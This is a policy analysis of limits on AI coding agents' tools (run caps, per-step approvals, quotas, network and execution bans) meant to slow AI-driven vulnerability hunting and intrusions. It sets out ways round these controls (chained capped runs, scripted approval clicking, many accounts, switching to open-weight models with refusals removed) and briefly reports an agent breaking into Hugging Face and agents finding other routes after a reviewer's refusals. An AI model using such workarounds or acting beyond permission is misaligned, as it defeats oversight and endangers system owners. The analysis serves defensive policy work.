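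In December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI wanted to know whether a model could find its own. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

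A one-hour cap would have interrupted all twelve of those runs. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so a real intrusion might well take longer and a cap would hinder it more. It is very unclear whether a series of one-hour runs, each leaving notes for the next, would also succeed. Stolen passwords and maps of a network are easy to write down, but access to a compromised machine can disappear between runs. I suspect a chain of capped runs would succeed less often and cost more than a single long run, and that the gap would narrow as models got better at taking notes.

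Newer models have become much better at long attacks. The testing company Irregular runs whole attack scenarios in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover when something fails. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Approving every step

A developer could instead require a person to approve each action. The kernel study gives a rough idea of how many approvals that would take. The stronger setting used about 130 tool calls per flaw, roughly 40 of which only browsed source code. This is an undercount because it excludes shell commands run outside the virtual machine.

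The next table shows how much time approval would add, based on assumed times per click. The last column gives the total in eight-hour working days for all 100 attempts, which reproduced 56 flaws.

| Time per approval | Human time per attempt | Human time for all 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 11 minutes | 18 hours, or about 2 working days |
| 20 seconds | 43 minutes | 72 hours, or 9 working days |
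| 60 seconds | 2 hours 10 minutes | 216 hours, or 27 working days |

Without approvals, someone could run all 100 attempts at once, unattended, and have the results in 71 minutes. Exempting actions that only read code would cut the approval times by about a third.

Approvals become a serious burden in a broad search. If each of Anthropic's thousand OpenBSD runs had needed 130 approvals at 20 seconds each, one person would have spent about 90 working days approving them. Requiring approval therefore undermines the main advantage of using many short runs, which is that nobody has to attend to them.

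These estimates assume that the attacker uses the approval prompts as intended. An honest developer has a reason to read each prompt, but an attacker running the agent in a disposable virtual machine does not, and can approve everything as quickly as the product allows. The five-second figure is probably too high. A small program that presses the approve button would reduce the human time to almost zero, unless the product could detect that no person was present.

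The model can also pack more into each request. The kernel agent had a single tool that compiled a test program and copied it into the virtual machine, two steps that a stricter product might count separately. A shell script can contain a hundred commands, or start a fuzzer that runs for a week. To prevent this, a product would have to refuse long scripts and stop background processes, which comes close to banning execution. Combining steps in one request also weakens a cap on the number of actions.

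Requiring approval is most useful for slowing unskilled attackers who want many results and won't write their own tools. It delays someone pursuing a single valuable target by only a few hours.

### Quotas for a whole account

A cap on the length of each run doesn't limit how many runs an attacker can start. An account-wide quota limits total run time, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting a search into shorter runs. This makes the quota the tighter limit on a broad search.

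With a quota of $200 of model use a month, an attacker with one account would need up to 100 months for a search as expensive as Anthropic's on OpenBSD, but a one-hour cap on runs might not have delayed that search at all.

The quota does much less against cheaper work:

- All 100 attempts in the kernel study cost $402 with the stronger setting, which is about two months' allowance for 56 known flaws.
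- The nano-analyzer scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel, on a much weaker model, came to less than $100.
- The fastest Zero Energy run cost an estimated $50, so an attacker could afford four like it every month.

In a separate project on a real system, AISI found that one model needed less than £150 of tokens to discover a five-step attack that gave an ordinary user access to other users' data. A quota small enough to prevent attacks at these prices would be too small for much ordinary programming. A cap on each run is therefore a better obstacle to network attacks than a quota, though a quota works better against wide searches.

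Limiting the number of simultaneous runs slows a search but doesn't reduce the total number of attempts. With one run at a time, the 100 kernel attempts would have taken 32 hours instead of 71 minutes. That delay matters to somebody trying to exploit a newly patched flaw before others install the patch, but hardly matters to somebody looking for flaws that have been in OpenBSD for decades.

There is some evidence that the number of flaws people find depends on how much searching they do in total. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked at serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026, when Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview, and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI warns that much of the increase could come from spending, since Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits, and that earlier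 models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. If so, rationing use should slow discovery even if the model stays as capable.

Quotas require the developer to add up activity across runs, which at least one company already does for other purposes. For users it considers high-risk, OpenAI has widened the context its monitoring systems examine, and it has improved its safeguards' ability to use information from several conversations. Counting tokens is easier than judging intent or knowing that two accounts belong to the same person. With a hundred accounts, the attacker in the $200 example could finish the OpenBSD search in a month.

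## Which products and models a limit can cover

A developer can impose a quota, a network ban or a ban on running code wherever the model's commands pass through its own software or servers. It has less control over customers who build their own software around the model, and none over people who use another company's model or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run with any tools.

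### Where the developer is in control

Developers have the most control over chat products and hosted agents, because their own servers run the commands. If the developer removes the shell from the container, the customer has no setting to restore it.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the cloud version of Codex launched with network access strictly disabled to protect users. Users told OpenAI that they understood the risks and wanted to decide for themselves whether to allow access. For instance, an agent may need a library that the user forgot to install during setup. OpenAI gave users the choice in June 2025.

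Someone using a chat product without a shell can still run the model's tests by hand and report the results to it, so a ban on code execution slows them down, but they can still use the same method.

The developer writes a local agent's program, but the program runs on the user's computer, so a ban on using the shell or the network is harder to guarantee than on a server. The model still runs on the developer's machines, and every pass of the agent's loop goes through them, so the developer can count passes and tokens wherever the commands run.

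API customers supply their own harness, so a developer can withdraw only the tools it hosts for them, such as the hosted shell that OpenAI added in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Changelog*, 2026). To keep API customers from combining a particular model with code execution, the developer has to keep the model out of the API, choose which customers get it, or ration its use.

Rationing API use is technically easy. Since July 2026, OpenAI has let API customers set a monthly spending cap, after which their requests fail, and an AI developer could impose its own cap the same way. But one API account may belong to a company with thousands of users, and a cap low enough to hinder an attacker would cut off the whole company. OpenAI allows such customers to attach an identifier for each end user, which helps it trace misuse but relies on the customer's cooperation. A limit would also have to cover resellers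 such as Amazon, which has offered OpenAI's models through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, since June 2026.

| Where people use the model | Who runs the commands | What the developer can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Developer | Bans on the shell and network, run length, quotas |
| Hosted agent | Developer | The same |
| Local agent | User | Run length and quotas, with bans on the shell and network less secure |
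| API | Customer, except for hosted tools | Quotas, withdrawal of hosted tools, or no access to the model |
| Open-weight model | Whoever runs it | Nothing after release |

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the API

Developers have released models in some products before others. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex to paying ChatGPT customers in every version of Codex: the desktop app, the command-line program, the code editor extension and the website. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) said OpenAI was "working to safely enable API access soon". API customers got the model on 24 February.

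GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity, the level below Critical. A High model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do either, but couldn't rule it out.

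OpenAI did not explicitly say in the launch post or the system card why it delayed the API. A possible reason is that many of the safeguards in the system card work account by account. Users had to log in to reach the strongest cyber capabilities, and OpenAI tracked each account's risk over time. That is harder when one API customer serves many users, and OpenAI planned to include the identifier for end users in the API launch. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, a day before its API release, it explained that "API deployments require different safeguards". Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, adds that full API access would have let customers automate the model at scale.

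The High rating can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also released GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex first, and that model did not reach High. OpenAI promised API access "in the coming weeks" and added the model to the API on 14 January.

None of these measures limited the model's tools. From the first day, Codex customers could turn on network access and approve commands outside the sandbox. Irregular tested a near-final version in the command-line program, with the sandbox and approval prompts switched off and up to 1,000 turns per challenge. The model's average success rate was 86% on simulated network attacks and 72% on finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI first released the model with a full set of tools in products where it could monitor individual accounts, and held back the channel where customers supply their own tools. It evidently cared more about knowing who was using the model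 than about limiting what the model could run.

No published figures compare misuse before and after 24 February. Such figures would be hard to interpret because OpenAI introduced new monitoring at the same launch and began sending some suspicious requests to the older GPT-5.2. The nineteen days gave the company time to observe customers in its own products before opening the API.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the government's request

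In June 2026, OpenAI restricted which customers could use its next major release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a limited preview of the flagship model Sol and two smaller models, Terra and Luna. At the US government's request, OpenAI offered all three only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of partners at around 20 organisations. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the government had to approve customers before they could get access.

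The partners could use the models through both Codex and the API, so this wasn't a tool limit either. Other customers had to wait for the wider release. The API opened to them on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. According to Aspen Digital, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, had tested the models and cleared them for public use.

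OpenAI complied with the request but objected to making it routine. It argued that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. It also expected cooperating to be the quickest way to a general release.

The preview's effect on attackers is unknown, but it can't have been large for those who found GPT-5.5 good enough, since that model stayed on sale with all its tools. A restriction on customers also doesn't cover the developer's own activity. OpenAI's agent was breaking into Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July, just as the preview ended.

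### Rival models

If one developer limits its tools, customers can switch to a competitor that doesn't. Mythos Preview gives an idea of how soon a competitor catches up, since Anthropic withheld the whole model from the public, a much stronger measure than removing its shell access.

Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, released later that month, was about three months ahead on the same measure. Some early comparisons had found the two models about equal, partly because they used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview and partly because the older benchmarks were too easy to separate them.

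By 26 June, OpenAI had reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Sol used about a third as many output tokens. It went on general sale through the API on 9 July, 93 days after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. However, Sol's safeguards block some of what it can do, so an attacker using it would not have had the skill that the benchmark measured.

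The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (August 2026) reports that four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview was the first to finish. Of the two most reliable, one succeeded in six of its ten attempts and the other in seven. The testers had turned off these models' system-level safeguards.

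A limit does more to slow vulnerability discovery when it covers a model that no other model can match. GPT-6 Astra may be such a model, but AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so it isn't yet clear how close other companies' models come. AISI expects to test those later.

A government could keep users from switching to a domestic rival without the limit by imposing the same limit on every developer in its country. The United States has not done so. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers share their strongest models with the government up to 30 days before release. Even a binding rule would leave foreign models available, and Aspen Digital notes that six of the seven best open-weight models in early July were Chinese.

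### Open-weight models

Once a model's weights are public, nobody can impose a tool limit on everyone who uses it, because each user chooses the harness, the machine and the network settings. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring and account bans fail too, because they depend on control over access. Users can often undo the model's trained refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies.

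Running the largest of these models takes powerful hardware. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each. But other companies host open-weight models and rent out access, often cheaply. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on one of its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June 2026, and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

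To measure how far the open models trail, testers find the newest closed model that an open one can match and compare release dates.

| Source | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 70 short security tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
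| Barry | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models at the time | Epoch AI's combined index | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Three new simulated networks | About 5 months, counting from the weights |

The third row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the last from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. In July it estimated 4 to 7 months, and in December it concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Four to seven months is therefore the best estimate for late 2026.

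The average gap between open and closed models hides a large difference between skills. The gap may hardly matter for finding flaws by reading code, since even small open models recognised the FreeBSD overflow when shown the right function, but it is much wider for writing exploits. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the most capable closed models did so in 20 on average. Its successor may not have caught up. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the new model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. AISI's December comparison used simulated networks, which test a broader set of skills.

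### How much delay a limit can buy

An attacker who is willing to switch models is held back only until an equally capable one is available with full tools:

longest possible delay = date of an unrestricted equal − date of the restricted model's release

For Mythos Preview, the gap was about seven months. Anthropic gave it to partners in early April, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November. The match is approximate because AISI compared Kimi with Mythos 5, but Epoch AI considers Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview. Open-weight models may not yet match Mythos Preview at building exploits.

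OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one of them will match it between January and April 2027. A tool limit that began with the release could have delayed users willing to switch models until then. A limit that began in December could delay them for one to four months, or less if a rival with full tools and weak safeguards matched Astra sooner. These dates assume that open models can follow a big jump as quickly as a small one. In July, AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would reproduce the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since done so on simulated networks, but Astra's success on Zero Energy is a further jump.

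The formula gives the maximum delay. A tool limit slows its users without stopping them, so the actual delay is shorter than if the developer had withheld the model. FuzzingBrain V2 ran on models from the Claude 4.5 generation, and by June an open-weight model could match Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated networks. An attacker with that open model and a good harness could probably get results similar to FuzzingBrain V2's, even if OpenAI or Anthropic limited their newest products. A limit can therefore only restrict access to what the newest closed models can do beyond the best open ones.

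### Whether defenders can use the time

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before anyone can get the same abilities without safeguards. A few months could matter, because if maintainers fix a flaw and users install the fix in that time, the flaw is gone when open models catch up.

Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75, according to Aspen Digital. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Assuming Anthropic's partners started on 7 April, patching the remaining 455 at the same pace would take about nine more months, which is longer than the gap. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic reported the flaws gradually, so many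 maintainers had only just heard about theirs. Well-staffed projects can go much faster, as Mozilla did in April.

Users then have to install the fixes. The median time to fully resolve a flaw in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers already exploit has risen from 32 days to 43. A five-month delay is more than three times that long, but the nineteen days for GPT-5.3-Codex and the thirteen for GPT-5.6 Sol are both shorter than the median.

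The delay also helps only if defenders have an advantage over attackers. A tool limit that applies to every customer slows both groups, so defenders fix fewer vulnerabilities in the time available. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) cites the coming spread of capable models, including open-weight ones, as a reason to give defenders the company's strongest tools first. Any tool limit meant to give defenders time to prepare would need a similar exception for vetted users.

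### Is a partial limit worth having?

Supporters of a partial limit argue that it can reduce the total harm without stopping everyone. They point out that most people who would misuse a coding agent are not experts and use the product they already have. Finding another model, paying for a host and setting up a good harness takes knowledge and effort, so some will give up, and others will switch to a weaker model and attack fewer targets.

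Opponents reply that the people who give up were never the main danger. Aspen Digital expects attackers to turn readily to open-weight models, which have fewer safeguards and no company monitoring their use, while defenders lose access to the best tools. It argues that restrictions will become less effective as open-weight models improve, and that the government should instead help defenders get capable models and learn to use them. The developer would also lose sight of what attackers who switch are doing, since it can't monitor a model on somebody else's server.

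A capable organisation can switch models quickly. When the safeguards on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests during its investigation of the July breach, it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. But Hugging Face's business is hosting AI models, and an inexperienced attacker with few resources would find the switch harder.

The disagreement is largely about which attackers cause the harm. Suppose a limit deters 80 of 100 potential attackers and the other 20 switch to another model. If all 100 would do equal damage, the limit prevents up to 80% of it. If the 20 who switch would have caused 90% of the damage, it prevents at most 10%. Nobody has good figures for these shares. Aspen Digital mentions two cases from 2026, a zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI and a ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. Neither case shows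 whether the attackers would have given up if one company's product had refused to run code.

Opponents of limits have their strongest case on finding flaws in public code, where open models are already good and an attacker loses little by switching to one. Supporters have a better case on exploit chains and long network attacks, where closed models have a larger lead. But that case holds only if the developer imposing the limit has the lead. If its model is no better than its rivals', the limit would mostly send its customers to them.

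## What the limits cost developers and defenders

A tool limit applies to everyone who uses a product, and most users are fixing bugs or adding features, not searching for vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so even a small delay per task adds up.

### One failing test in four configurations

Suppose a test in the photo organiser fails because pictures taken around midnight appear under the wrong day. The first fix makes that test pass but breaks another. The second fix works but needs a newer version of a time zone library. The table counts the steps the developer has to do by hand, apart from making the request and reviewing the final change.

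| Manual steps | Chat only | Reading agent | Sandboxed agent | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the error message to the model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy two source files to the model | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Put the first fix into the project | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the tests again | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the new error message | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Put the second fix into the project | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
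| Install the library | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tell the agent to carry on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Run the tests a last time | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **8** | **2** | **0** |

The biggest difference is between the reading agent and the sandboxed agent. Each further failed fix would add three steps for users of the first two configurations and none for the others. If each step took a minute, a developer who fixed five such bugs a day would lose 40 to 50 minutes without a shell, and 10 minutes with a shell but no network.

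If the full agent needed approval for everything except reading, it would interrupt the developer six times: for three test runs, two edits and one installation.

### Fixing bugs without running code

Coding agents run tests often, but they can fix most ordinary bugs without doing so. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found an average of 8.8 test runs per task in 7,745 public logs of agents fixing bugs. They then gave three agents the same 200 bugs, with and without permission to run the project's code. The bugs came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects. It checks each fix with tests the agent can't see.

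| Agent and model | Bugs fixed under the ban, of 200 | Bugs fixed with no restriction, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 127 | 131 |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 147 | 148 |
| OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model | 20 | 20 |

This ban was only an instruction in the prompt, although the researchers also left the projects' libraries uninstalled. Claude Code still tried to run tests about 0.8 times per bug, and about half of those attempts gave a usable result. Lin and colleagues repeated 100 of the bugs with the ban enforced, and Claude Code fixed 63, compared with 67 when unrestricted. A hundred bugs are too few to distinguish a four-point loss from chance. The prompt-only ban cut Claude Code's token use by 56% to 62% and its running time by about half.

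Two findings help explain why the loss was so small. When Claude Code and Codex succeeded, they had nearly always edited the right file, whether or not they could run code. Their own tests also often missed bad fixes. Among failed attempts that the agent had tested, the tests had passed in 81% of Claude Code's cases and all of Codex's.

The same restriction hinders the search for flaws much more. PAGENT, the agent that writes crashing inputs, triggered about 42% fewer flaws without feedback from its runs. This supports the case for a ban on execution, since it suggests that a ban would hinder ordinary repair less than the search for flaws.

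But the benchmark doesn't measure all the work the ban creates for developers. Under the ban, Claude Code produced 127 good fixes and 73 failures, and SWE-bench's hidden tests showed which were which. A developer has no such tests and has to run the program to find out which fixes work. The benchmark's bugs also came with written descriptions, and the models tested are about a year old. Lin and colleagues note that running code may matter more for improving a program's speed or fixing security flaws.

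There is less evidence about newer models. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had models make a series of changes to the same projects, with the tests from earlier changes either visible or hidden. Visible tests raised the success rates of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 4 to 5 points. Some of that gain came from names and conventions that the models could learn by reading the tests, so it doesn't measure the value of running them alone.

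A coding agent can lose most of its tools and still run code. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) compared Claude Code and Codex with their normal tools, with a shell and basic file browsing, and with a single tool that runs Python and shell commands. Success rates across the three setups differed by less than three percentage points. The single tool was about 25% cheaper than the next-cheapest setup for Claude Code on computation tasks, and 20% cheaper for Codex on repairs. Because every setup could run code, the study can't show what users would lose under an execution ban, but it suggests that a ban would have to block every way of running code. An agent that lost its shell but kept a Python tool would work about as well as before, for both developers and attackers.

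### Whether new code is secure

Running code also helps a model write secure programs. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, tested a system called FALCON on 119 security-sensitive programming tasks. GPT-5.4-mini wrote each program, and FALCON then looked for flaws in four steps:

1. An attacker model writes short scripts that try to make the program misbehave.
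2. FALCON discards scripts that fake a success, for example by replacing the function they are supposed to attack.
3. It runs the remaining scripts in a sandbox and records what the program does.
4. Fixed rules judge the recording, and a model judges the cases that the rules can't settle.

If an attack works, the first model sees the script and the recording and revises its program. After five rounds, the share of programs that both worked and passed hidden security tests had risen from 61% to 87%. Le and colleagues compared this with three other kinds of feedback:

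| Feedback | Improvement according to the feedback itself | Improvement on the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| CodeQL, a conventional code analyser | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| A model that reads the source code | 16.0 points | None |
| Tests for which a model also predicts the right output | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

The third row is the closest to an agent that isn't allowed to run code. The reviewing model rated the programs as increasingly secure, but the hidden tests showed no improvement. The last row shows that running code isn't enough, because the model can be wrong about what the program should do.

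FALCON helped much less with changes to full repositories. Averaged over three coding agents, the share of tasks that passed the security tests rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, for example from 20% to 25% with GPT-5.4. Those agents normally have a shell already, so this gain probably came on top of the benefit of ordinary testing. An execution ban would remove both FALCON's gain and ordinary testing, so a limit intended to slow the discovery of flaws could leave more flaws in new software.

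### Working without a network

Without network access, an agent can't install a missing package, read the current documentation for a library or test code that depends on an online service. If the photo organiser uploaded pictures to a storage company, for example, an offline agent could write the upload code and test it against an imitation of the service, but couldn't find out that the real service had changed its rules last month.

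*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, of which 720 needed permission to go outside the sandbox. Many such requests are for routine network calls or simple Python scripts. Cursor likewise reports that its sandboxed agents most often ask for permission to access the internet.

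A small share of actions can interrupt a large share of tasks. If each action independently had a 7.2% chance of needing to leave the sandbox, a task of 20 actions would have a 78% chance of including at least one that did. The true figure is likely to be lower because these actions probably cluster in certain tasks. Some of them also don't need network access.

Under current defaults, the developer can approve such a request and the agent continues. Under a tool limit, the request would fail and the developer would have to do that part by hand, as with the time-zone library. Allowing downloads during setup would prevent many of these failures, but not those where the agent discovers midway that it needs something else. An allowlist of package services would prevent most of those too, and the remaining failures would mainly affect work that depends on live services.

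Someone also has to keep allowlists up to date. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring. A company with a platform team can handle that work more easily than a developer working alone.

### Long tasks and heavy use

Most coding sessions would not reach a one-hour cap. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. In early January 2026, one stretch of work in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. That threshold had been under 25 minutes three months earlier, and it fell slightly between mid-January and mid-February.

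Long runs are rare but account for a disproportionate share of the work, since one 45-minute run lasts as long as 60 typical ones. They also include some of the jobs that developers would most like to hand over completely. Suppose the photo organiser has to move from one image library to another. The agent has to change every file that uses the old library, and the program may not compile until it has finished. If a cap stops the agent halfway, the developer returns to a broken program.

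After a time cap stops a run, a second run can pick up from the files the first one left behind, and the same is true for an attacker. The cap mostly means that the agent has to reread some files and someone has to restart it. This is more disruptive overnight. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 p.m., which ran until 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes for the morning. A one-hour cap would have stopped that run at 11 p.m.

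Demand for large jobs has grown quickly. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May 2026, 81% of individual Codex users had asked for at least one task that would take a person more than half an hour, and about 26% had asked for one that would take more than eight hours. A model made these estimates from a small sample of users. The times are for a person, and an agent may finish an eight-hour task much faster.

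Even without limits, people often have to step in during large tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined tasks that would take one of the company's researchers four to eight hours. Over half of the successful ones needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases) or to get diagnostic information or test results (21%). A cap is more disruptive than these pauses because it can stop the agent when the agent needs no help.

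A quota would affect heavy users most. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of model time a day at API prices. A quota of $200 a month would last that researcher about a third of a day. Few outside developers use nearly as much, but a quota high enough for those who do would also allow attackers heavy use.

### Approval fatigue

Requiring approval for every step leaves the agent with all its tools, but people who see many permission prompts stop reading them and approve almost everything, a habit known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an approval rate of 97%. A high rate is partly to be expected, because most prompts concern harmless commands. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to occasional questions about the direction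 of the work.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands at permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

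The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also making the case for its classifier. Still, the decline during a session fits how people behave in real use:

- About 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.
- Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version have written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which amounts to allowing almost anything.
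- New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions behind them in more than 40%.

Experienced users still supervise Claude Code. They interrupt it in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for new users, and they seem to step in when they see it going wrong.

Developers of coding agents have responded by making the agents ask for permission less often. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, and Cursor says that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. At OpenAI, a second agent now reviews requests to leave the sandbox, which a person would otherwise have to answer. In an illustrative sample of 720 requests, it approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found another way to proceed four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

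Mandatory approvals would reverse this progress. Developers would see more prompts and read them less carefully, making it easier for a hijacked agent to get a harmful command approved. Permanently blocking network access avoids this problem because there is nothing to approve. Automatic reviewers also avoid the fatigue, but they would do little to slow bug hunting. They check for actions that destroy data, leak secrets or reach outside the user's environment, and testing a copy of FreeBSD on one's own machine does none of these.

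### Why defenders need to run code

Defenders have to run code to confirm a flaw and to repair it. A working test case helps maintainers trust a report, as it did at Firefox. After confirming a flaw, the defender has to find the underlying mistake, change the code, check that the original test case no longer causes a crash, and make sure everything else still works.

A program may crash far from the mistake that caused it. *DebugHarness* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, which runs Ruby programs. mruby keeps a cache of recently used methods. When it removed a method, it failed to clear the cache, so a later call could use an entry that was no longer valid. The function that removes methods wasn't in the crash report because it had finished before the crash. An earlier repair agent, which could read only the report and the source code, had failed to fix this flaw.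 Sun and colleagues' agent ran the program in a debugger and traced the invalid entry to its source. The fix was to clear the cache at that point.

They tested the agent on 200 real flaws in C and C++ projects, using DeepSeek-V3.2:

| Version of the agent | Flaws repaired, of 200 |
|---|---|
| All debugging tools, including one that can replay a crash backwards | 179 |
| Ordinary debugger only | 164 |
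| No debugger | 154 |

Losing the advanced tools lowered the repair rate most for use-after-frees, from 86.7% to 70.6%. Running a program backwards makes it easier to see when the program freed the memory and what used it afterwards. Debuggers can also mislead. The version without one repaired five flaws that the other two versions missed, mostly because compiler optimisation had made the debugging information unreliable.

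Even the version without a debugger had a crash report and an input that triggered the flaw, both of which come from running the program. Under a full execution ban, a person would have to supply them. Removing the debugger alone lowered the score by 12.5 percentage points, while preventing Claude Code from running the Python projects lowered its score by one to four points. The models and tests differ, but an execution ban would probably hurt security repairs more than everyday bug fixing.

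Whether it would also hurt defenders more than attackers depends on what the attacker wants. If each check took an hour, a maintainer would need 96 hours to check the candidates left after FuzzingBrain V2's filtering, while an attacker who only wanted to crash the program would need about three. If building and testing each of the 35 fixes by hand took another hour, the maintainer would need 131 hours in total, or about 16 working days. But an attacker who wanted control of the machine would also have to build an exploit without running code, which the maintainer doesn't have to do.

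Defenders can reduce some of their burden. Many established projects have servers that build the program and run its tests after every proposed change, so a maintainer can submit the model's fix and copy only the failures back to the model. Organisations with enough engineers can call the model through the API and build their own harness, as Mozilla did on top of its fuzzing system. A limit in a coding product would barely affect these organisations. It would mainly affect defenders who rely on the product because they have no time to build anything else.

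### Exempting defenders

Supporters of tool limits can reply that AI developers should exempt defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic already give vetted security teams more access than they give the public. An exemption could remove most of the burden for a large company that has a security team and can prove its identity.

Special access would work less well for people who defend software but don't work in security. A volunteer who maintains a small library may fix a dangerous overflow because a user reported a crash, without thinking of it as security work. That volunteer has little reason to apply for access before the report arrives, and may not have time to wait for approval afterwards. Companies' products may depend on the library, so a delay in fixing it can affect far more people than the maintainer.

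Students need the tools to gain the experience that a reviewer might ask about. Someone learning to confirm a buffer overflow has to run programs that crash, preferably many times. A university could vouch for its own students, but not for people teaching themselves.

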